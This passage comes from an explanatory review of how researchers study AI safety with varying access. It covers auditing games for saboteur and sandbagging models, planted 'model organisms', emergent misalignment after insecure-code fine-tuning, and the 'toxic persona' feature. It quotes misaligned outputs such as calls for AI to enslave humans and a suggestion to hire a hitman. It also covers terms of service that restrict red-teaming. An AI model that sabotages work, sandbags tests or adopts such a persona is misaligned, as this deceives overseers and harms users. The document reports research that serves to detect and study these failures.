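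Without the human, the program would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its reviews of single conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

Unlike an outsider, the auditors knew what Anthropic's internal work looks like. That gave them an advantage because the saboteurs mostly behaved normally outside that work, and Treutlein and colleagues say that such models should be difficult to tell from harmless ones without data from the relevant setting. This supports the sixth step of the argument by Casper and colleagues. Even when auditors use only prompts, knowing how a company uses its model helps them write the right ones.

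*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partner organisations. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could. The red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and gave the three harmless ones odd habits to mislead the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones.

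In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. It found the model it had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing. Detectors that read the models' internal activity worked better than studying their answers, but the harmless models' odd habits caused false alarms. Further training was the most useful method, as the fifth step of the argument by Casper and colleagues would predict, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made them look as though they had been underperforming on purpose.

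This is the clearest case in which black-box testing failed and deeper access helped, but it is a single game with one blue team. The red team trained the flaw in directly, as a dishonest developer might, so the result may have little bearing on flaws that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that their main success, which came from further training, may also depend on the artificial way they made the models deliberately underperform.

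### How the flaw got there

All these experiments rely on planted flaws, and the way researchers plant them affects which tools work. Cywiński and colleagues found that internal inspection had looked unrealistically effective on the secret word in their first draft because their small, repetitive training set had left an obvious trace in the model's internal activity. When they retrained two of their three kinds of model with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in, the effect shrank.

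*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. A "model organism", a term borrowed from biology, is a model with a flaw that researchers planted for study. The researchers took 80 existing models that followed a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and in particular had made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from an ordinary model's. The researchers therefore planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

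They then reran nine interpretability tools. One, the logit lens, shows which words a model would predict if its computation stopped partway through. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool may therefore fail in a game because the organisers damaged the model, and it might still work on an undamaged one.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools they tried helped the agent find the racial bias, but one of them, a steering vector, made audits for the age bias worse. Black-box audits succeeded mainly when the model mentioned the patient's race, age or gender in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). This is encouraging for behavioural testing as long as models write out their real reasons, but Casper and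 colleagues doubt that they reliably do.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a problem that arises in ordinary training may be spread more widely. This would favour white-box tools, which makes their weak results in AuditBench stronger evidence against them. Most of these experiments are not fully independent, because Samuel Marks, who led the 2025 game, is an author of all the later ones except the study by Wang and colleagues.

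### Black-box methods that need more than an API

The experiments mostly favour the reply to Casper and colleagues on whether looking inside a model currently finds more planted flaws than testing it from outside. The exception is models that deliberately underperform on tests. But some of the "black-box" methods in these studies need more access than a chat window or an ordinary API gives. Cywiński and colleagues describe having a model continue a half-written user message as non-standard access. The most successful AuditBench tool sends the model raw text without the usual chat formatting, which hosted chatbots don't normally allow.

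The agent with chat alone is therefore the closest match to an ordinary API customer, and it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised that by 22.5 percentage points, over three times the gain from white-box tools on the models where they helped most. A developer could let auditors send raw text to a model on its own servers and write the start of the model's answers, without releasing any weights.

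## Emergent misalignment studied at three levels of access

Emergent misalignment, the effect that CrowdStrike suspected behind R1's insecure code, arose unintentionally, unlike the flaws that researchers planted in the auditing games. Outside researchers reported it in February 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. By June, other outside researchers had linked it to a pattern of activity inside small open-weight models, and OpenAI had looked for its cause inside GPT-4o.

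### Insecure code through a fine-tuning API

A fine-tuning API lets researchers train a closed model on data they choose and then question the resulting model, but they can't see what the training changes inside it.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature a year after the first report, describes a training set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security hole, without comment or warning. One answer, for example, copied a file and then gave every user of the computer permission to change it. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on separate coding tasks.

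The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and, when a user complained about her husband, a suggestion to hire a hitman. The researchers used GPT-4o to score every answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

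To find out which part of the data mattered, Betley and colleagues trained several control models:

- One set learned from secure code. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's safeguards, and this control tested whether that alone explained the result.
- Another learned to comply with harmful requests. These models did comply, but they didn't volunteer harm in answer to harmless questions. The insecure-code models did the reverse, and typically still refused openly harmful requests.
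- A third set learned from the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching purposes.

None of the controls became broadly misaligned. The third is the most informative because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers, so training on concealed security holes teaches it to behave like someone who wants to harm the user.

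This design required control of only the training data, so API access was enough. It also required OpenAI's tolerance. The company helped fund the work, which found a weakness in its own model, by supplying computing credits through its programme for outside researchers.

The 20% figure depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Either rate shows that the effect exists, but the lower one is a better guide to how often it appears.

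### A direction inside small open models

The same insecure code had a much weaker effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, which gave misaligned answers only a few per cent of the time. To study the mechanism, researchers first needed a small model that showed the effect clearly.

In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and three co-authors trained chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, the models reached misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), reports that a model with only 14 billion parameters reached 40% while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. This coherence matters because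 a model that training has merely damaged can also produce alarming text.

Turner and colleagues also got the effect from an extremely small change to the model. They used the smallest version of low-rank adaptation, in which the two thin tables of the add-on shrink to single lists of numbers, *b* and *a*. For an input *x*, a layer with weights *W* then computes

W′x = Wx + (a·x) b

The add-on can only push the result along the fixed vector *b*, by an amount that depends on the input, so it works like a steering vector whose strength the model sets. If so little new information can make a model broadly harmful, the model could probably already produce most of the harmful behaviour.

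In a companion paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a matching direction in the model's internal activity. They made a steering vector from the difference in average activity between misaligned and aligned answers, and called it a misalignment direction. Adding it to an ordinary model made that model misaligned. They also removed it, which for a direction *v* of length 1 means replacing the activity *h* with

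h′ = h − (h·v) v

Removing the direction *v* from a model's activity *h* takes away only the part of *h* that lies along *v*. If *h* were (3, 4) and *v* were (1, 0), this would leave (0, 4). Removing the direction made many different misaligned models more aligned.

Open weights also let Betley and colleagues test a popular explanation that the effect comes from post-training. Alibaba publishes the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so they trained it on the insecure and secure code as well. Because the base model answered every question with a program, they had to embed the questions in the code of a small web application to get usable replies. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the post-trained version in the same setting, but it did not after training on secure code. Post-training therefore can't be the whole cause. The exact rates are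 less reliable, because an answer in this format can be both insecure code and a hostile remark.

### What OpenAI found inside GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers could examine the model in which the effect had first appeared. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and recorded how active each feature was.
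2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each of these to the original model, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and subtracted it from the misaligned versions.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten most effective features most strongly.

The strongest of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to prompts in which users try to get past a model's refusals by giving it a character to play. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

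Wang and colleagues explain the effect through characters that the model learns to imitate during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes them more likely, which can include a character who would give them. That character also has views on other subjects, such as humanity and how to get rich quickly, so the change spreads to those subjects too. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, provided some direct support. After the researchers rewarded it for insecure code or bad advice, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. OpenAI's API hides that reasoning from outsiders.

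This account largely matches the work on open models. In both, shifting a model's activations along one direction increases or reduces the misbehaviour. OpenAI also interpreted the direction and found that the mixture of active features varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

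Since the studies came out in the same month, OpenAI's results are a fairly independent check on the outsiders' results. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its results on GPT-4o. The nearest substitute is to look for the same kind of feature in models with public weights. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) covers four such models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team also searched a million documents from a public pre-training collection for the source of these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

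Internal access also gave earlier warning. When OpenAI mixed bad data into good data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the examples were bad, while the behavioural test still detected no misalignment. A developer could check for this after every training run, but a fine-tuning customer can't. Repairing a model known to be misaligned takes much less access. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score down to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice worked almost as well.

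Wang and colleagues admit that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, prepared questions readily elicited it, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training. The blue teams in the auditing games had none of these advantages.

### A dispute that only open models can settle

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the shared direction and the persona explanation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Soligo and colleagues had found values mostly above 0.8 between models trained on different data. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data:

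| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The direction carries over between conversational data sets, but much less to code. When the researchers took the direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

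They propose a simpler rule, that harm spreads to questions that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 questions was from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and data, questions that were further away got less harmful answers after training (average rank correlation −0.73). They averaged the scores of up to 20 similar questions at a time, so predictions for single questions are probably weaker. When they instructed a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to an evil character.

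This is good evidence against a complete switch of character. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account, in which training strengthens certain features, because a strengthened feature could well be more active on questions that resemble the training data. The two groups disagree more sharply about code. OpenAI found its toxic persona feature active in GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and in those trained on bad advice. The disagreement may come from differences between GPT-4o and Olmo, or from the methods. Subtracting averages picks up everything that changed in the model, including its habit of answering in code, while an autoencoder is designed to separate these changes. Repeating the test of Li and colleagues on GPT-4o would decide between these explanations, and only OpenAI can do that.

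Two models with the same direction may still produce it in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the same network components are responsible in each.

### From open models to closed ones

Emergent misalignment appears in both closed and open models, but its strength varies a great deal. Betley and colleagues found higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in OpenAI's smaller models, and Turner and colleagues found that the rate rose with model size in every family except Gemma. In a broader 2026 test, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on secure code and, separately, on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

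GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67, but it is based on only 13 models and an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, and it comes mostly from models above 200 billion parameters. On a ten-point scale, the gap between the secure and insecure versions was 3.74 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.38 for GPT-4o. So a large open model can be a better subject for this research than the closed model where the effect was discovered, if a laboratory can afford to run it.

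Small models are still useful with other training data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 scored worse on their alignment test. But reckless medical advice is much closer than code to the test's questions about harm and safety, so some of the effect may just be the models learning the task.

Costa and Vicente's *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) made the most direct comparison, using the original secure and insecure code on two closed models and two large open ones. GPT-4o scored the answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

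| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 has a larger decline than GPT-4o in the last column, but part of it came from fine-tuning itself, since Qwen3 also lost 11 points when fine-tuned on secure code. Compared with the secure version, insecure code lowered GPT-4o's score by 28 points and Qwen3's by 21. OpenAI's service updated all of GPT-4o's weights, while the researchers trained the Qwen models with low-rank adaptation, so the table can't show whether the remaining difference comes from the models or the training methods.

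In the same study, Costa and Vicente asked four models to fill in a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 different people. All four gave more extreme answers after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose one end of the scale in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The researchers think training on insecure code weakened the models' ability to tell characters apart. They examined this directly in Qwen3, where internal activity for different characters varied along fewer directions than before. They had only questionnaire answers for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so extending the explanation to those models is an assumption.

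Results from open models also differ on whether stopping training early is a good remedy. Betley and colleagues saved Qwen2.5-Coder every ten training steps and concluded that stopping early was not a simple fix, because the model's skill at writing insecure code and its misalignment increased too closely together. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every five steps. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill. They note that OpenAI's service doesn't give customers these intermediate versions. For GPT-4o, they instead cut the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, to 3% of the default. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

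Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, and that the rates vary with the judge and scoring threshold. They replaced the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. Across eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data, models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. A small open model that matches GPT-4o's 20% rate may therefore be a poor stand-in for it. The benchmark has not yet covered a closed model.

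### What is left of the fine-tuning services

OpenAI's fine-tuning service never included the company's newest models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1, from April 2025, as the largest leading model that the public could still fine-tune there in June 2026. (The *International AI Safety Report* also lists GPT-5, which may have been open only to some customers.) OpenAI is winding the service down, and since 2 July it has refused new training jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A university group that trains a few models for a paper and then spends months writing it is more likely to be refused than a business whose product uses a fine-tuned model every day. Unless OpenAI makes exceptions, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the original experiment on GPT-4o after 6 January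 2027.

Safety is one argument for closing such a service. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a fine-tuning API to misalign a model by training it on data that is wrong but looks innocent. Betley and colleagues make a similar point about detection, since the training examples needn't contain the kinds of harm that result.

Little is public about how OpenAI screens training jobs. In March 2026, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum reported a job that kept failing at a step named "moderation eval refusals_v3", which suggests that the company tested whether a newly trained model still refused harmful requests. Such a test would probably miss emergent misalignment, because the insecure-code models still mostly refused those requests. Whatever screening OpenAI used, it did not stop Costa and Vicente from training both GPT models on the insecure code.

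Researchers may still be able to do this kind of work on two other closed model families. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud service and Claude through Amazon's. None of the experiments described here used either family. Researchers can instead fine-tune open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 on the original data published by Betley and colleagues. Open models give them the intermediate versions and internal activity that OpenAI's service didn't provide, but experiments on these models can't show whether the next closed model has the same weakness.

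## Pythia and OLMo, models released with their training data

Fine-tuning an open model shows what extra training does to an existing model, but not what the first and longest stage of training did, because most companies that publish weights keep the training text secret. With a fully open model, researchers can search that text, follow the model through saved versions of its weights (checkpoints), or use the published code to train a new model on altered text. The final weights reveal little about how the model changed during training. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model's internal state can change abruptly even when a developer only adds more training data from similar sources.

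### Pythia

In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published Pythia, the first family of language models built for studying how behaviour changes during training and with size. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained two models of each size, one on a large public text collection called the Pile and one on a copy with the duplicates removed. The models processed the text in the same order, and EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each of the 16 models.

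Because the Pythia models process the same text in the same order, researchers can separate the effect of size from the effect of data. If a document appears at training step 60,500, a researcher can compare the checkpoints from steps 60,000 and 61,000 to see whether a model learned something from that stretch of text. If the 12-billion-parameter model learned it and the 70-million-parameter model did not, the difference must come from size.

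In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers returned to a checkpoint from late in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and repeated the last 7% of training (21% in another version). The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping than the originals. Each pair was identical up to the checkpoint, so the difference comes from the changed pronouns.

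Pythia is now dated. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Some researchers now use Pythia to check results from newer models. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) studies how well a model's internal activity predicts activity in the two halves of the human brain, and when during training a difference between the halves emerges. The main experiments used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, the first after a billion tokens and the last after about four trillion, with each checkpoint trained on about two and a half times as much text as the one before. The study then used two Pythia models to test whether the result was specific to OLMo.

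### Ai2's OLMo models

OLMo, short for Open Language Model, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Ai2 announced the project in May 2023. Olmo 3, which dropped the capital letters, followed in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published what *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the whole "model flow", meaning the data, code and model versions from every stage:

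| Stage | What the model learns from | What Ai2 published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | A very large collection of text | The data and the code that prepared it, training code, base models and checkpoints |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Sample answers to imitate | The samples and the resulting model |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | The pairs and the resulting model |
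| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for good answers | The training tasks and the final model |

The intermediate versions let researchers find out which training stage caused a behaviour. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training and the user's own variety of a language, used the versions from every stage of six Olmo models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its appendix identifies the exact file for each version, so another group can load the same versions. With a closed model, the researchers would have had only the final version.

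In December 2025, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* reports a gain of more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The extra training took about 113,000 processor-hours, which few university groups could pay for.

Ai2's newest language models, Olmicro, are much smaller. This modern counterpart to Pythia was released on 30 November 2026 and consists of five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 trained the smallest in about a day on eight processors and the largest in about a week on 128, which is roughly 112 times as much computing. A trend line fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points. A group with little money could therefore test an idea on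 the small models and have some reason to expect the result to hold at 2.7 billion parameters, though the trend line was not checked on models a hundred times larger.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in April 2025, looks for the exact wording of a model's answer in the text the model learned from. The paper that introduced it describes the method:

1. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
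2. It multiplies together how common each token in a stretch is, and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. Three tokens with frequencies of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 give 0.000000001, so the tool would prefer them to a common phrase such as "in the end".
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each remaining stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they resemble the whole conversation.

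An index prepared in advance makes it possible to search trillions of tokens in a few seconds.

A match identifies only a possible source, because the model may have learned the fact from another document that words it differently, and the tool can't find paraphrases. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes work by Arb Research and several universities, which used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that reworded copies of test questions can make a model's progress look better than it is. Ai2 also mentions outside studies of how models reason about drug names and whether they lack knowledge from after their stated cutoff dates. Ai2 chose these examples itself, but a study of cutoff dates would be hard to do without the training data.

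### Removing text about biological threats

Researchers can search the training data for a possible cause of a model's behavior, then change the data to test it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the filtering experiment that the Singapore Consensus cites. It tested whether a model that never learned about biological threats would be safer to publish than one that learned about them and was then trained to refuse questions about them.

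They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first filtered the training text, using a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and then a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Another model, trained on the unfiltered text, served as the baseline.

The filtered models did poorly on questions testing knowledge related to biological threats, but the researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Existing defences added after training had struggled to last more than a few dozen steps.

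The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker could get around much of the filtering by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. Their results come from small models, and a larger one might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which a filter can't remove without making the model useless to biologists.

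### Adding stories about good and bad AI

Vetter and colleagues found many stories about villains in public training text, but that doesn't prove the stories make models misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested a closely related idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or attack humans. A model that learns from this text, and then learns in post-training that it is an AI, might behave like the AIs in the text.

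The researchers again trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied the text about AI in the training data. One model got ordinary data, and another got data with discussion of AI filtered out. A third got extra synthetic documents describing AI systems behaving badly, and a fourth got extra ones describing them behaving well. They then gave the models situations in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action.

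The model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut this to 9%, and extra documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

Choosing at random would produce the harmful action half the time, so 45% suggests that the ordinary model had little preference. The documents about good behaviour gave it a strong preference against that action. It is less clear how well the test predicts conduct, because a model that has learned from many documents what a good AI would choose may pick that option on a test and still act differently during a long task with tools. But the effect lasted through post-training, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend only on the wording of the test.

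Neither experiment could have started from a finished model, because researchers can't take away text a model has already learned from. Methods that try to make a model forget mostly hide the knowledge, so a little fine-tuning often brings it back. Both experiments also needed a second model with the same design and training except for the text in question. A developer of a closed model could run the same comparison, but an outsider would have to train both models. The cost of that training explains why the models were small, and it is still unknown whether the results hold for the leading closed models. O'Brien worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

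### Why researchers want base models

Post-training hides much of what a model learned from its pretraining text. Someone who wants to know whether a political slant comes from that text or from later training needs the base model. Betley and colleagues used base models in this way to check whether post-training caused emergent misalignment. Groups that develop their own post-training methods also need a base model, because a finished chatbot's refusals and habits would affect their results.

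Companies don't always publish a base model. OpenAI released only post-trained versions of its gpt-oss models. Meta and Alibaba have published base versions of several of their models, but without the training text. Ai2 published all the post-training data for Tülu 3, but the model starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, so its pretraining data isn't public. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses a strict definition of "fully open" that excludes a related Ai2 research agent because its starting model came without complete data.

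Several recent releases do meet the stricter standard:

| Release | Date | Parameters | Versions published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Base models, checkpoints and each post-training stage |
| Instella-MoE (AMD) | September 2026 | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion work on each token | Every major stage |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI) | October 2026 | 8 billion in one version | Base model and each post-training stage |
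| Olmicro (Ai2) | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Base models and 1,707 checkpoints |

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the proportions of its training data mixture, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists every data set with its licence, so that outsiders can check what the models were trained on.

### What researchers do with open weights

Most research on open models uses weights without the training data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted how. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed papers published between 2019 and 2024 and found 258 that needed open weights. They compared these with 137 papers that used closed models and sorted all the work into eight kinds:

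- Five are possible only with weights: further pre-training, compressing a model, combining models, modifying a model, and measuring how models run on particular hardware.
- Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly require weights, because closed services allow only limited versions of them.
- Prompting works with any model. The papers on closed models did almost nothing else.

Four families account for most of the 258 papers: Mistral (66 papers), Llama 2 (58), Llama 3 (50) and GPT-2 (49). GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was far behind the best models by 2024, but it is small enough for almost any laboratory to analyse in detail. University researchers contributed to nearly 90% of the papers and company researchers to about half. American organisations contributed to 64% and Chinese organisations to 38%, with some papers counted under both.

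The total of 258 counts some papers more than once because they used more than one model family, and there are 242 different papers. Miller and colleagues looked only at papers that name a model in the title or abstract, and reviewed at most the 100 most cited for each family. The sample therefore misses papers that used Llama 3 without naming it there, and most of the recent work that had not yet collected citations. Miller and colleagues also kept only the open-model papers that needed weights. Because of these choices, the study shows which kinds of research open weights allow, but not how common each kind is or how many researchers with open models only prompt them. All the papers predate DeepSeek R1's release. None of the eight families was fully open, so the study can't show what access to the training data adds.

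### Open weights without disclosure

A company can publish a model's weights without saying how it made them. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing and models, and about how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are known for open-weight models, scored between 26 and 32 on the Index. Anthropic, which publishes no weights for its Claude models, scored 46. IBM had the highest score, 95, and it publishes weights, so a company can be transparent and publish weights too. The Index found companies most secretive about training data, computing, and the effects of their models after release. A researcher who downloads DeepSeek's R1, for example, still can't read the text it was trained on.

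The scores measure how much a company discloses, and a company can score well by describing its data without releasing it. A description would be of little use for the experiments with filtered text.

### Size, money and Ai2's team

Fully open models are smaller and weaker than the leading closed ones. Olmo's largest version has 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion. *Project Greenhouse* mentions a larger fully open model with 535 billion parameters that was in training in October 2026, though it uses only 23 billion of them for each token. Until such models are finished and tested, a researcher studying a dangerous ability that appears only in the strongest systems will probably not find it in a fully open one.

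The small models are enough for many questions about how training works, but they depend on a few organisations with money to train them. At Ai2, the chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. By May, at least ten former staff had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, according to the technology news site GeekWire. They included Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led OLMo, and several of its main engineers. They were only about 5% of the roughly 200 people Ai2 had in March, but they were the core of the team that built the models. Ai2 called it a small number of departures and said that its mission had not changed.

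The reasons were partly financial. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Ai2's main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions, which has replaced a yearly budget with funding for individual proposals. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* adds that the foundation prefers applied AI to expensive research on models. Other donors also have particular uses in mind. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change.

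Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training and has also left Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got a big post-training project started after Olmo 3. Ai2's newest language models, the Olmicro suite, are base models.

The main funding for larger open models comes from the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA, which in August 2025 awarded Ai2 $75 million and $77 million respectively for a five-year national project to build fully open models. That is about $30 million a year, and a single leading closed model can cost several times as much to train. Noah Smith, a University of Washington professor who leads the project, stayed at Ai2, and Iz Beltagy now leads research on Olmo. The project's computing cluster started work in the spring of 2026, and in October Ai2 released training code for much larger models. Jon Peddie Research reported that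 Ai2 expected the first major model about 18 months into the project, which would be early 2027 if the project began with the award. As of late 2026, Ai2 still appeared to have an interim chief executive, Peter Clark.

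## Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour for researchers

Fully open models are smaller than the leading closed ones, so a researcher who wants to test the strongest systems usually has to open an account with the company that runs them and accept its terms of service. In early 2024 the leading companies' terms forbade much of what safety researchers do, such as bypassing a model's refusals or prompting it to write hate speech. The companies could close the account of anyone who broke these terms, or sue them.

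In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith or block their access. Over 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a March 2024 open letter with the same request, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The signatures show that the complaint was widely shared, but not how often companies had punished research.

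### Evidence that the terms deterred research

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. They say more about Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

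The rest of the evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers chose milder tests than they thought necessary, such as testing text instead of images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, because a person who runs a model on their own computer has no account that a company could close. Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed, since it leaves out people who never started such research. The conversations therefore show how the terms could discourage research, but not how much research the terms prevented.

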